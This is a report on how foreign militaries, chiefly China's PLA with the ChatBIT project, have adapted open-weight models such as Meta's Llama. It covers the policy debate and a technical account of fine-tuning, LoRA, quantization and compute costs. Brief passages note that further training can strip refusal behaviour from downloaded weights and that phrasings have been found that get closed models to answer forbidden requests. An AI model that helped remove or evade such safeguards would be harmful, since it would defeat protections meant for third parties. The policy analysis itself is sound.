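# Foreign military adaptation of open-weight AI models such as Llama

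## Open-weight models and the line between civilian and military use

An open-weight artificial intelligence (AI) model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes. Businesses, researchers and hobbyists do this every day, and armed forces can too. In the best-known reported case, a group that included researchers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, built a tool called ChatBIT on one of the Llama models published by the US company Meta. Such adaptation matters for any international agreement that would set different rules for civilian and military AI, because both kinds of system may be built from the same downloaded weights.

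### Weights, base models and fine-tuning

Llama and similar models write text by taking a sequence of words, predicting the next word, and repeating the step, as Meta explained in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model computes each prediction through a long series of arithmetic operations, and the weights are the numbers that these operations apply to the input. The weights start out more or less random. In training, a program feeds the model a piece of text, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The largest version of the first Llama had 65 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

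According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, performance also depends on the architecture (the layout of the arithmetic), the training data and the training procedure. However, someone who only wants to use the finished model needs just the weights, the architecture and some freely available software. A trained model is stored as a set of files. At two bytes each, 65 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

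Long general training produces a base model, which can then be fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights the base model already has, so the model keeps most of its grasp of language while it picks up the vocabulary, facts or habits of the new material. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, describes two examples. BOE, a Chinese maker of display panels, built a model for its factories on top of Chinese open-weight models, using its own production-line data. AI Singapore worked with the Chinese company Alibaba to adapt Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. An army could follow the same steps with field manuals or intelligence reports instead of production-line data.

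NTIA judged that customising a model, as fine-tuning does, takes far less technical knowledge, computing power and other resources than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen. Developers train many models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, but those refusals are stored in the weights like everything else the model has learned, so further training can remove them. Whoever removes them can then pass the altered model on.

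Distillation is another way to make a new model. A developer sends a large number of questions to an existing model, collects the answers, and trains a second model, usually a smaller one, to answer in the same way. This does not require the first model's weights, so a competitor that has only bought access to a model can copy some of its abilities even if the weights are private. Developers also distil their own models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta distilled a family of small models from a larger one that it was then keeping private.

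### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed model is one whose weights are kept private. Customers can use it only through a service run by its developer or a host, either on a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Because every request passes through computers that the developer or host controls, the developer can refuse customers, monitor how they use the model, and withdraw access from those who break its terms.

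OpenAI told the US government that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked groups that were using its models to assist in cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that it could not have done so if it had published the weights, since the groups would have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, but the technical point is sound. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, points out that these groups had chosen closed models, so hostile users may turn to closed models even when open ones are available. A closed model's safeguards can also fail. Users have found phrasings that get closed models to give forbidden answers, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

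The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers over someone who runs a downloaded copy. NTIA observed that the developer cannot rescind access or moderate use, and taking the files off a website does little once people have copies to share. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove it. A licence may still restrict what users do, and many licences include an acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses, but a developer will struggle to enforce a licence if it cannot see breaches.

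When a model runs locally, no question, document or answer has to leave the user's own computers. Hospitals and banks value this because they handle confidential records, and a military staff with classified documents has the same reason to want it. This privacy also hides military work such as targeting studies. NTIA concluded that US developers cannot determine when or how foreign militaries use their published weights. It said it was unknown how much open-weight models add to a rival's military research beyond what that rival could do without them.

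Developers can choose from several levels of access between fully open and fully closed. They can give weights only to vetted researchers, for example, or widen access in stages. A user can also build a closed product from an open base model, and military adaptation fits this pattern. An army has no reason to publish its fine-tuned version of a public model, and other states may never learn that it exists.

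Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". In software, that phrase means anyone may read, change and use the code for any purpose. Many open-weight models don't meet this definition because their developers withhold the training data or forbid some uses. People's Daily wrote that for AI models the phrase mostly means open weights. Military adaptation depends on access to the weights, whatever the developer calls the release.

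### Llama, Muse and Meta's present policy

Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta granted access case by case, to researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use, so the first Llama was not an open-weight model in the sense used above. On 3 March someone posted the weights on BitTorrent, and they kept circulating even though Meta had copies taken down from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, offering the weights for general download and allowing most commercial use. Llama 3 followed in April 2024, Llama 3.1, with a version of 405 billion weights, in July, Llama 3.2 in September and Llama 3.3 in December. On 5 April 2025 Meta released two models of the last generation, Llama 4, and announced a larger third, Behemoth, that it did not release. From Llama 2 onward,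 Meta's acceptable use policy forbade military use, although in 2024 Meta made an exception for US defense work.

In 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a new model family, Muse, and its policy on weights changed twice. The first model, Muse Spark, was closed. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) reported this break with Llama in its headline on 8 April. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the same day that the family would also include open models.

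The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August. It has 30 billion weights, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses. Zuckerberg published an essay with it, arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States should answer Chinese open-weight models with better ones of its own. Meta also promised to release Muse Spark 1.2 as an open model. Nolan described it as Meta's most advanced model then on the market.

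Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October and presented the model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download it under a licence with some commercial limits, and the release came with software support for fine-tuning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It needs only modest hardware for its size. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 816 gigabytes, and Meta reports that two desktop Apple computers with roughly a terabyte of combined memory can run the whole model. NTIA had suggested in 2024 that large models would tend to stay in commercial data centers, where legal orders have some force. That check now looks less reliable, and it never applied to a state with its own data centers.

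Meta's newest models are closed, however. Three days before it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the company launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models, as services available through its API and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). The small Muse Ember followed through the API on 9 November (Meta, *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). As of early December 2026, Meta publishes some strong models but keeps its strongest closed, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do with their most advanced models.

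Open-weight models would still be available even if Meta changed its policy. Copies of Llama downloaded in 2023 and 2024 still work, and Chinese companies publish weights on a large scale. People's Daily, citing China's industry ministry, reports more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese open models. The same article describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent release by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the largest open model in the world.

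### Rules based on use and rules based on development

An agreement to limit AI has to define what it limits. One option is a use-based boundary, which treats a model as civilian or military according to what it is used for. Suppose a treaty requires its members to submit AI models to international safety testing, except for models that serve national defense. A model that helps a shipping company plan its routes would need the test, but the same model would be exempt once a navy adopted it to plan the movement of warships.

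A development-based rule, such as a ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain level of capability, applies to how a model is trained or released, regardless of who later uses it. The United States has considered something close to such a ban. In an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, President Biden asked for advice on "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these by their broad training data, their size (at least tens of billions of weights) and their ability, existing or easily added, to perform tasks that seriously threaten security. The definition did not depend on who used a model, and it covered models even if their developers had added safeguards. NTIA, which gave the advice, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on publishing the weights of such models or to rule them out permanently.

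The choice between regulating use and regulating development matters because a general-purpose model has no single purpose that a rule could target. A use-based rule restricts only the uses that cause concern, but someone must find out what each user is doing. A development-based rule can be applied at a single point, to a small number of known companies. However, it restricts a shipping company as well as a navy, based on a forecast of what the model might do.

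States have military and diplomatic reasons to exempt military models from an AI treaty. NTIA listed target recognition, signal detection, combat simulation and the control of drone swarms among the possible applications, and a government that expects its rivals to pursue these will be reluctant to bind its own forces unless it can check that its rivals are bound too. Checking is difficult because inspectors who examined a military model closely enough to confirm that it met the rules might learn what the armed forces can do with it and where it fails, and few states would show that to a potential enemy. Negotiators who insist on covering military models may also lose the major military powers altogether, whereas an exemption might let those powers accept limits on commercial AI. The exemption would remove from the treaty some of the uses most likely to kill people, but some governments may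 not sign without it.

Such a bargain assumes that civilian and military models are separate, or at least that states can tell them apart. Open release puts that assumption in doubt. A company may train a model for civilian customers, pass every test that the civilian rules require and publish the weights lawfully. A foreign army may then download the weights and use them unchanged. It is unclear how a boundary based on use can apply when the same file serves both civilian and military purposes.

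## The reported Chinese military uses of Llama

The public evidence of Chinese military work on Llama consists almost entirely of papers and patent applications that Chinese researchers published themselves. Two accounts brought it to a wide audience on 1 November 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, by Pomfret and Pang for the news agency Reuters, described three of the papers. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, discussed a larger set. Reuters also quoted Cheung as an expert, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

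### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a chatbot for questions about military affairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, published in *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Their subject was open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and social media. They wrote that existing language models invented facts too often for direct use in this work, and they set out to make a more dependable one.

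Three of the six authors, including the first, Zhang Huaping, work at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and a fourth works at Minzu University of China. The other two work at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, classifies both universities as civilian. The paper's only listed grant came from Beijing's natural science foundation. Academy researchers were a minority in this joint project, though Cheung describes ChatBIT as their work.

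The group collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Cheung writes that Chinese researchers have also used classified documents and live operational data to adapt Llama, but the footnote cites an article about police work, and Zhang and colleagues say their own data came from the internet.

The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that the research group LMSYS made by fine-tuning Llama on conversations shared by users. ChatBIT scored higher on four automatic measures, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. According to Cheung, the researchers also published sample answers, in one of which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the question wrong. On a question about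 two measures that Chinese analysts use to evaluate weapons, ChatBIT gave a detailed explanation and Vicuna gave a superficial one.

### What the scores measure

BLEU and ROUGE both compare a model's answer with a reference answer that the testers have chosen, and both count shared words. BLEU began as a measure of machine translation. It takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the model's answer and finds what share of each kind also occurs in the reference. If those four shares are p1 to p4, the score is

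BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty that lowers the score of an answer shorter than the reference and otherwise equals 1. ROUGE starts from the reference instead. In its basic form, ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's single words that turn up in the answer, and ROUGE-2 is the same for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. Researchers usually multiply all these scores by 100.

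Suppose the reference answer is "The laboratory develops drones for the army" and a model answers "The laboratory develops drones for the navy". Six of the seven words match, so ROUGE-1 is about 86, and BLEU is about 81. Both scores are very high even though the answer gets the main fact wrong. "Its engineers build unmanned aircraft for soldiers" would be right, but it would score much lower because the only word it shares with the reference is "for".

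A gain of two or three points therefore shows that ChatBIT's wording came somewhat closer to the reference answers than Vicuna's did. Fine-tuning on military dialogues would tend to produce that result even if the model learned few new facts, since it would pick up the usual phrasing of such answers. The gain is also hard to judge without the scores themselves, because two points matter much more to a model that scores 5 than to one that scores 50. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, and the sample answers offer some support for this. But the group chose the samples, and a description of a US Army laboratory is something an analyst can find with a search engine. A test of military value would have measured whether analysts who used ChatBIT worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

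Vicuna was also a weak baseline. It had no special military training, and its first version was more than a year old when the ChatBIT paper came out. A specialised model should outperform a general one of the same size on the subject it was trained for.

Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. The figure refers to Vicuna, which ChatBIT was compared with, but some readers made the common error of taking it as a rating of ChatBIT. The reference to GPT-4 is also wrong. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the chatbot reached more than 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, with GPT-4 as the judge. Vicuna's developers called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Nobody has published a comparison that places ChatBIT at 90 percent of GPT-4.

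### Which Llama the group used

Each of the two November 2024 accounts is also inconsistent about the base model. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, five months before Meta released Llama 2. Cheung also calls it Llama 2, but cites Meta's paper introducing the first Llama and says the model was trained on one trillion tokens. That figure fits the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on about twice as much.

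ChatBIT's base model is more likely to be the first Llama than Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", without a version number. Meta used that capitalization for the first Llama and dropped it for Llama 2, although other researchers have not always followed the change. The choice of Vicuna does not settle the question, because LMSYS built Vicuna's early versions on the first Llama and version 1.5, released in August 2023, on Llama 2. Among newspapers that carried the Reuters story, Pakistan Today printed "Llama 13B" and The Japan Times printed "Llama 2 13B". Haver omits the 2, but RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, still gives the base as Llama 2.

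The paper appeared in the journal's third issue of 2024, which Reuters and Haver date to June, but Cheung's footnote gives March, perhaps because Cheung read the issue number as a month.

The version matters because Meta meant the first Llama only for approved researchers, and it became public through a leak. If ChatBIT, the most famous military adaptation of an "open" model, was built on the first Llama, the group either used a leaked copy or got the weights through an approved researcher. The difference had little practical effect by the time the paper appeared, since anyone had been able to download a Llama 2 model of the same size for almost a year. Still, ChatBIT is weaker evidence about deliberate open release than most commentary assumes, and it may be as much evidence of how hard it is to keep weights private once many people have them.

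### Jamming, simulated forces and police work

The clearest military uses of Llama 2 come from China's defense industry. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state-owned aircraft maker, used it in a simulation of self-defense jamming, in which an aircraft transmits radio signals to confuse enemy radar. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Detection & Control* in October 2024.

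In the AVIC system, as Cheung describes it, Llama 2 chooses the broad settings for the jamming, and a second program makes rapid adjustments as the enemy manoeuvres. The second program is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour those with higher rewards. With Llama 2 involved, the reward rose by about 25 to 31 percent, and the program wasted fewer actions.

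This result is more substantial than a gain of a few BLEU points because it concerns performance at a task rather than the wording of an answer. But the researchers defined the reward for their own simulator, so a 25 percent rise does not mean that 25 percent more aircraft would survive. A real radar crew would also change its methods in response to the jamming. The paper's title refers to training jamming strategies, so Llama may contribute mainly before any flight, and an aircraft could then carry the finished jamming program without Llama.

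Researchers at an institute under China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), an arms maker under US sanctions, proposed using a language model to direct computer-generated forces, the opponents and allies in military training software that no human player controls. Older computer-generated forces tend to follow fixed scripts, so trainees learn to predict them. The language model would read the state of the simulated battlefield, form a plan, and supply varied scripts for individual units to carry out. One of the researchers' diagrams shows a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They presented the work at a systems engineering conference in August 2024. Cheung gives no measured results and writes only that the work could improve PLA training.

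The policing papers concern domestic security, and the police are not part of the PLA. One, in the trade magazine *China Security and Protection* in June 2024, discusses language models for "smart policing". Another, in the journal of Zhejiang Police College that August, draws on the experience of the police in Yueqing, a city on China's east coast. Cheung, citing these papers, describes Llama-based systems that would summarise incident reports, sort events by type and suggest which calls officers should answer first, using crime records, social media posts and transcripts from surveillance. Cheung puts the jamming and policing work under a heading that describes the models as "deployed", but the text below it describes a jamming simulation and policing methods still under study.

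### Evidence of actual use

None of these papers shows that a Chinese military unit uses Llama in its work. Pomfret and Pang noted that the ChatBIT group did not say whether the model had entered service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. China's defense ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not reply to questions. ChatBIT appears to have been at an early stage of development, since the group wrote that it would explore using the model for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions after technical improvement.

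Haver searched more widely for evidence in June 2025, using patent applications, procurement notices and company publications as well as academic papers. Several PLA bodies had named Llama in patent applications:

- In September 2024 the Academy of Military Science's Systems Engineering Institute applied to patent a way of summarising intelligence from public sources. The application mentions Llama and Llama 2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and several Chinese models.
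- In October 2024 the National University of Defense Technology proposed a system that processes satellite images in response to a user's request. The application refers repeatedly to the 7-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and of Code Llama, Meta's model for programming.
- In December 2024 the Academy's information research center applied to patent a method for turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. The first inventor is Geng Guotong, one of the authors of the ChatBIT paper. The application names Llama as one of several possible base models.

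The October application is the strongest evidence of the three because it repeatedly refers to particular Llama models. Lists of many models are weaker evidence, since applicants often name alternatives so that a patent will cover them, and a mention of Claude or Llama does not show that anyone ran the model. Even so, the applications show that PLA researchers remained interested in Llama after ChatBIT and that at least one ChatBIT author continued similar work.

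DataExa, a Chinese contractor that lists PLA commands among its customers, announced in October 2023 that it had developed a "military large model" on a software platform that included Llama, BLOOM (an open-weight model from an international research project) and the Chinese model ChatGLM. If the announcement is accurate, DataExa was working with Llama for military purposes months before the ChatBIT paper. But a DataExa video from the following month shows the intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, so Llama's role in the product is unclear.

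Haver judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry had used Llama and other foreign models to build intelligence tools. But Haver did not check the technical claims in the Chinese documents, and warned that people who build or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate. The procurement records contained three notices that were likely attempts to buy generative AI for intelligence work, none of which named Llama, according to Haver. Haver concluded that it was unclear how much the PLA would use generative AI for intelligence work and how well it would perform.

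Testimony to the US Congress has added little about Llama. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025. In written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) drew "a straight line" from AI briefings that the company gave Chinese officials from 2015 to the recent news that China was developing military models on Llama. The testimony contains no documents or observations about the PLA's use of Llama beyond that news. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025) reported that she had left the company in 2017, more than five years before the first Llama, and that Meta called her claims false. The link is doubtful in any case, because Chinese researchers could get the weights from the internet without any help from the briefings.

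In December 2025 James Mulvenon, an analyst of the Chinese military at Pamir Consulting, told another Senate subcommittee that the PLA was already deploying AI systems throughout its forces. He said these systems included large language models and relied on a mix of Western and Chinese technology (Mulvenon 2025). This is a stronger claim about deployment than the 2024 papers support. But his statement is mainly about US chips and does not mention Llama. It makes it more likely that the PLA uses language models, without showing which ones it chose.

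### The dispute over significance

Cheung told Reuters that the papers were the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically studying open models, especially Meta's, for military purposes. The later patent applications support this claim about research, though "systematically" may be too strong for a few projects at separate institutes with no sign of a common plan. Cheung's own article goes further and concludes that the adaptations are improving China's defense capabilities. The only evidence for that is the researchers' own tests.

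Meta played the matter down. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president for AI research at the company, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models and questioned what the group had achieved. The comparison is misleading because it sets fine-tuning data against the data used to train a base model. LMSYS had fine-tuned Vicuna on only about 70,000 conversations. Pineau's question about new capabilities is fair, though, because a modest collection of internet dialogues can make a model more fluent in military subjects but is unlikely to give the PLA knowledge it lacked.

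Meta also argued, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), that one outdated Llama model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. Fortune shared some of these doubts and noted that it was unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT. The model was old, since Meta had already released Llama 3 by the time the paper appeared, but its age limits only what ChatBIT can do. A group that has learned to collect data and fine-tune one model can repeat the work on a better one, and Meta has since published much stronger weights, most recently those of Muse Spark Open.

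William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that the United States could keep China out, citing extensive collaboration between leading Chinese and American AI scientists. In 2023 the center had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general artificial intelligence. His argument is persuasive about ideas and methods, which spread through people and papers, but less so about weights. A company that keeps its weights private denies others the finished model, even if rivals can eventually train their own.

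In Washington, the reports quickly led to an argument about open release. In a press release of 8 November, *Moolenaar* (2024), the House Select Committee on China described ChatBIT as a platform that supported the PLA with real-time intelligence and decision-making, which neither Reuters nor Cheung had shown. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said China was using American technology to "tip the global balance of power". Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have effectively stopped US developers from publishing weights. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* instead made the case for American open models. According to a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, open models have real benefits for research, but the drawbacks of publishing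 weights can be expected to outweigh them at some point as models improve. A law like the ENFORCE Act might have kept later Llama models from the PLA, but it would have come too late for ChatBIT because the weights of both possible base models were already circulating by July 2023.

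## How an open model is adapted for military work, and what it costs

To fully adapt an open-weight model for military use, developers choose a base model, collect text, train the model in up to three stages, compress it, and install it on an isolated network. Many skip some of these steps.

Four projects outside China show the process in more detail than the accounts of ChatBIT do. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three generations of TRACLM, a model made at the US Army's Research and Analysis Center. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how EdgeRunner AI, an American military AI software company, trained one of OpenAI's open-weight models. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025) describes the adaptation in France of a Mistral AI model for a competition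 on defense language. The most complete account is *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), from two South Korean universities and the defense company Hanwha Systems, which paid for most of the project.

### Choosing a model and collecting text

The choice of base model depends on the hardware it will run on, the languages it handles and its licence. Ruiz and Sell began with RedPajama, a model with 3 billion weights, because it was small and came from a reputable source under a permissive licence. They moved to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 for the second generation of TRACLM and to Mistral-7B for the third. They reported this in October 2024, the month before Meta exempted US defense work from its ban on military use. Park and colleagues chose the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on American doctrine with funding from a South Korean defense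 company.

Choosing a model poorly suited to the task creates extra work later. According to Cheung, Chinese researchers who adapted Llama found that its training data contained too little Chinese text and too little about military affairs.

The developer then turns manuals, regulations and news reports into clean text, cut into short passages. Ruiz and Sell used simple scripts to download more than 4,300 unclassified documents, about 80 million tokens, from the US Army's publishing website. Park and colleagues took 8,119 documents, or 126 million tokens, from public websites of the US armed services and defense department. A foreign army could do the same. The organisers of the French competition supplied about 9,000 documents, of which 2,864 came from inside the defense ministry, and the newspaper group Ouest-France added 10,910 articles.

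Most failures at this stage are mundane. Rousseau and colleagues ignored pictures, handled tables poorly and could not remove every web-page header. Filtering out too much text can also hurt performance. Park and colleagues had language models grade 15,000 passages, trained a small model to imitate the grades, and used it to discard the lowest-graded 15 percent of their corpus. When they discarded 30 percent instead, the model trained on the remaining text did worse on defense questions than one trained on the full corpus.

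### Three stages of training

Continued pretraining repeats the original training task, predicting the next word, on the new corpus. This improves the model's handling of military vocabulary and facts, but it can damage skills the model already had. Developers reduce the damage by mixing in ordinary text. Park and colleagues added about 10 million tokens from the web to their 107 million tokens of military text.

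The French team had more trouble, partly because it started from a version of Mistral-7B that already followed instructions. A software fault stopped its first models from producing the marker that ends a text, so they kept writing indefinitely. After the team fixed the fault, some models still gave overlong or repetitive answers. The original Mistral model scored 3.24 out of 5 for its summaries, but one version scored 2.58 after continued pretraining and instruction tuning. Adding 5,891 general-purpose examples in French to the tuning data raised the score to 3.66.

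A model fresh from pretraining tends to continue whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer by training it on questions paired with good answers. Writing hundreds of thousands of pairs by hand would take years, so developers have a larger model write them from the corpus. For the third TRACLM, an open-weight Mistral model produced about 500,000 pairs from Army documents and graded them, with up to ten attempts for each kind of question on each passage. Rousseau and colleagues used OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1-mini to write about 90,000 examples from the competition's documents. Training on another model's output is a form of distillation, and it allows closed models to contribute to military adaptations too.

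Generated pairs contain errors that the new model may learn. One French question asked what "the message" from General Leclerc's aircraft meant without saying which message, so nobody could answer it without the source document. Training on too narrow a range of examples also harms performance. When Park and colleagues tuned their model on defense questions alone, it averaged 56.0 on general tests, compared with 61.7 when they included general examples.

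FitzGerald and colleagues trained military facts into their model with 1.6 million question-and-answer records and made more than 40 complete training runs to find good settings. The results were most sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the weights. In one pair of otherwise identical runs, a learning rate ten times higher raised the error on infantry questions from 35 percent above the final model's level to 515 percent above it. An inexperienced team could easily spoil a good model by setting the learning rate too high.

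Preference optimisation trains a model on questions with two answers each, one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. Park and colleagues made about 19,000 defense pairs by having a model write fluent answers with deliberate flaws, such as a missing condition or an unsupported claim, and mixed them with 273,000 general pairs. Cheung, citing the AVIC paper on radar jamming, reports that Chinese researchers used the same method on Llama. A pair whose "better" answer is wrong will train the model towards the error.

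### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Training also requires keeping several extra numbers in memory for each weight, so a model that runs comfortably on one chip may need several chips to train. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, beside it. The adapted matrix is

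W' = W + BA

W is an m × n matrix, B is m × r, and A is r × n, where r, called the rank, is small. The product BA is the same size as W, so the two can be added. B starts as all zeros, so W' equals W at first, and training gradually moves the model away from its original behaviour.

Together, B and A contain r × (m + n) numbers. The 13-billion-weight Llama, for example, has 40 layers, and the relevant matrices have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million weights each. At rank 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses, the added pair for one matrix holds 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920 numbers. Adapting two matrices in every layer takes 81,920 × 2 × 40 = 6,553,600 numbers, or about 0.05 percent of the model's weights. At two bytes each, they fill a file of about 13 megabytes, small enough to email to anyone who already has the base model.

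Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, the file storing the adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can permanently add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, an army could keep one base model and swap in different small matrices for logistics, intelligence or translation.

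The ChatBIT group probably used LoRA, since Cheung cites the group's paper when describing the technique. It is less clear how well LoRA suits teaching a model a large body of new facts. The method is based on the assumption that the necessary change to each matrix is simple enough for a low rank to capture. Hu and colleagues tested it on tasks such as classifying sentences, summarising conversations and writing database queries. The makers of TRACLM, SALUTE and the French models all trained every weight. Rousseau and colleagues left a comparison with LoRA for future work.

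### Compression and isolated networks

A trained model may still be too large to run on a laptop or in a vehicle. Quantization shrinks it by storing each weight with fewer bits, so 13 billion weights that take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits take up 6.5 gigabytes at four. FitzGerald and colleagues trained their model at 16 bits and then converted most of it to a four-bit format. Rounding the weights slightly changes the model's calculations, so a developer has to test the compressed model again. EdgeRunner's published scores are for the compressed version. Cheung writes that Chinese military researchers also use quantization to make models small enough for computers near the front line.

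The last step is to install the model on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. A small model can run on ordinary hardware. FitzGerald and colleagues ran their project's base model, gpt-oss-20b, on a MacBook Air at 23 tokens a second, or about 17 English words, which is faster than most people read. The model reached 95 tokens a second on a more powerful MacBook Pro and 262 on a desktop graphics card. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 ran at 155 over the internet.

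An isolated model has no access to events after its training. Software can partly make up for this through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a local store of documents and adds the relevant passages to each question. Park and colleagues tried it with the chat version of Qwen3-8B, without any defense training. The model's score rose from 55.2 to 60.4 on open-ended defense questions and from 77.3 to 80.9 on multiple-choice questions, while their fully trained model scored 64.5 and 86.0. Retrieval gave roughly half the benefit of full training without changing the model's weights, but each answer took 3.9 seconds instead of 0.4.

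Adapting an open model for some military work may cost little more than a computer and a document store. Ruiz and Sell's center used T0, a general-purpose open-weight model, on classified networks during an Army experiment in 2022. T0 summarised and sorted documents well enough in many cases but handled Army jargon poorly, so the center developed TRACLM.

### The computing cost

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

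C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens that pass through the model in training. Each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

ChatBIT has 13 billion weights and a training dataset of 100,000 records. If each record contains 500 tokens and the training passes over the data three times, D is 100,000 × 500 × 3, or 150 million tokens, and C is about 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

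Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip introduced in 2020, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the training achieves 40 percent of that speed, one chip finishes in about 26 hours, which would cost about $50 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A single A100 does not have enough memory to train all 13 billion weights in the usual way, so a team with one chip would need LoRA or a similar method. LoRA would also shorten the job, since Hu and colleagues measured a 25 percent speedup on GPT-3.

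The assumption of 40 percent is reasonable for well-run training. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) puts Meta's figure for the largest version of the first Llama at 49 percent. *ALLaM* (2024), which describes a model for Arabic and English, reports 135 to 167 trillion operations a second on each A100, or 43 to 54 percent of the chip's maximum. Smaller teams may do worse. The formula implies that the chips used for SALUTE's continued pretraining ran at less than a fifth of their maximum speed. At that rate the example would take about 60 hours instead of 26.

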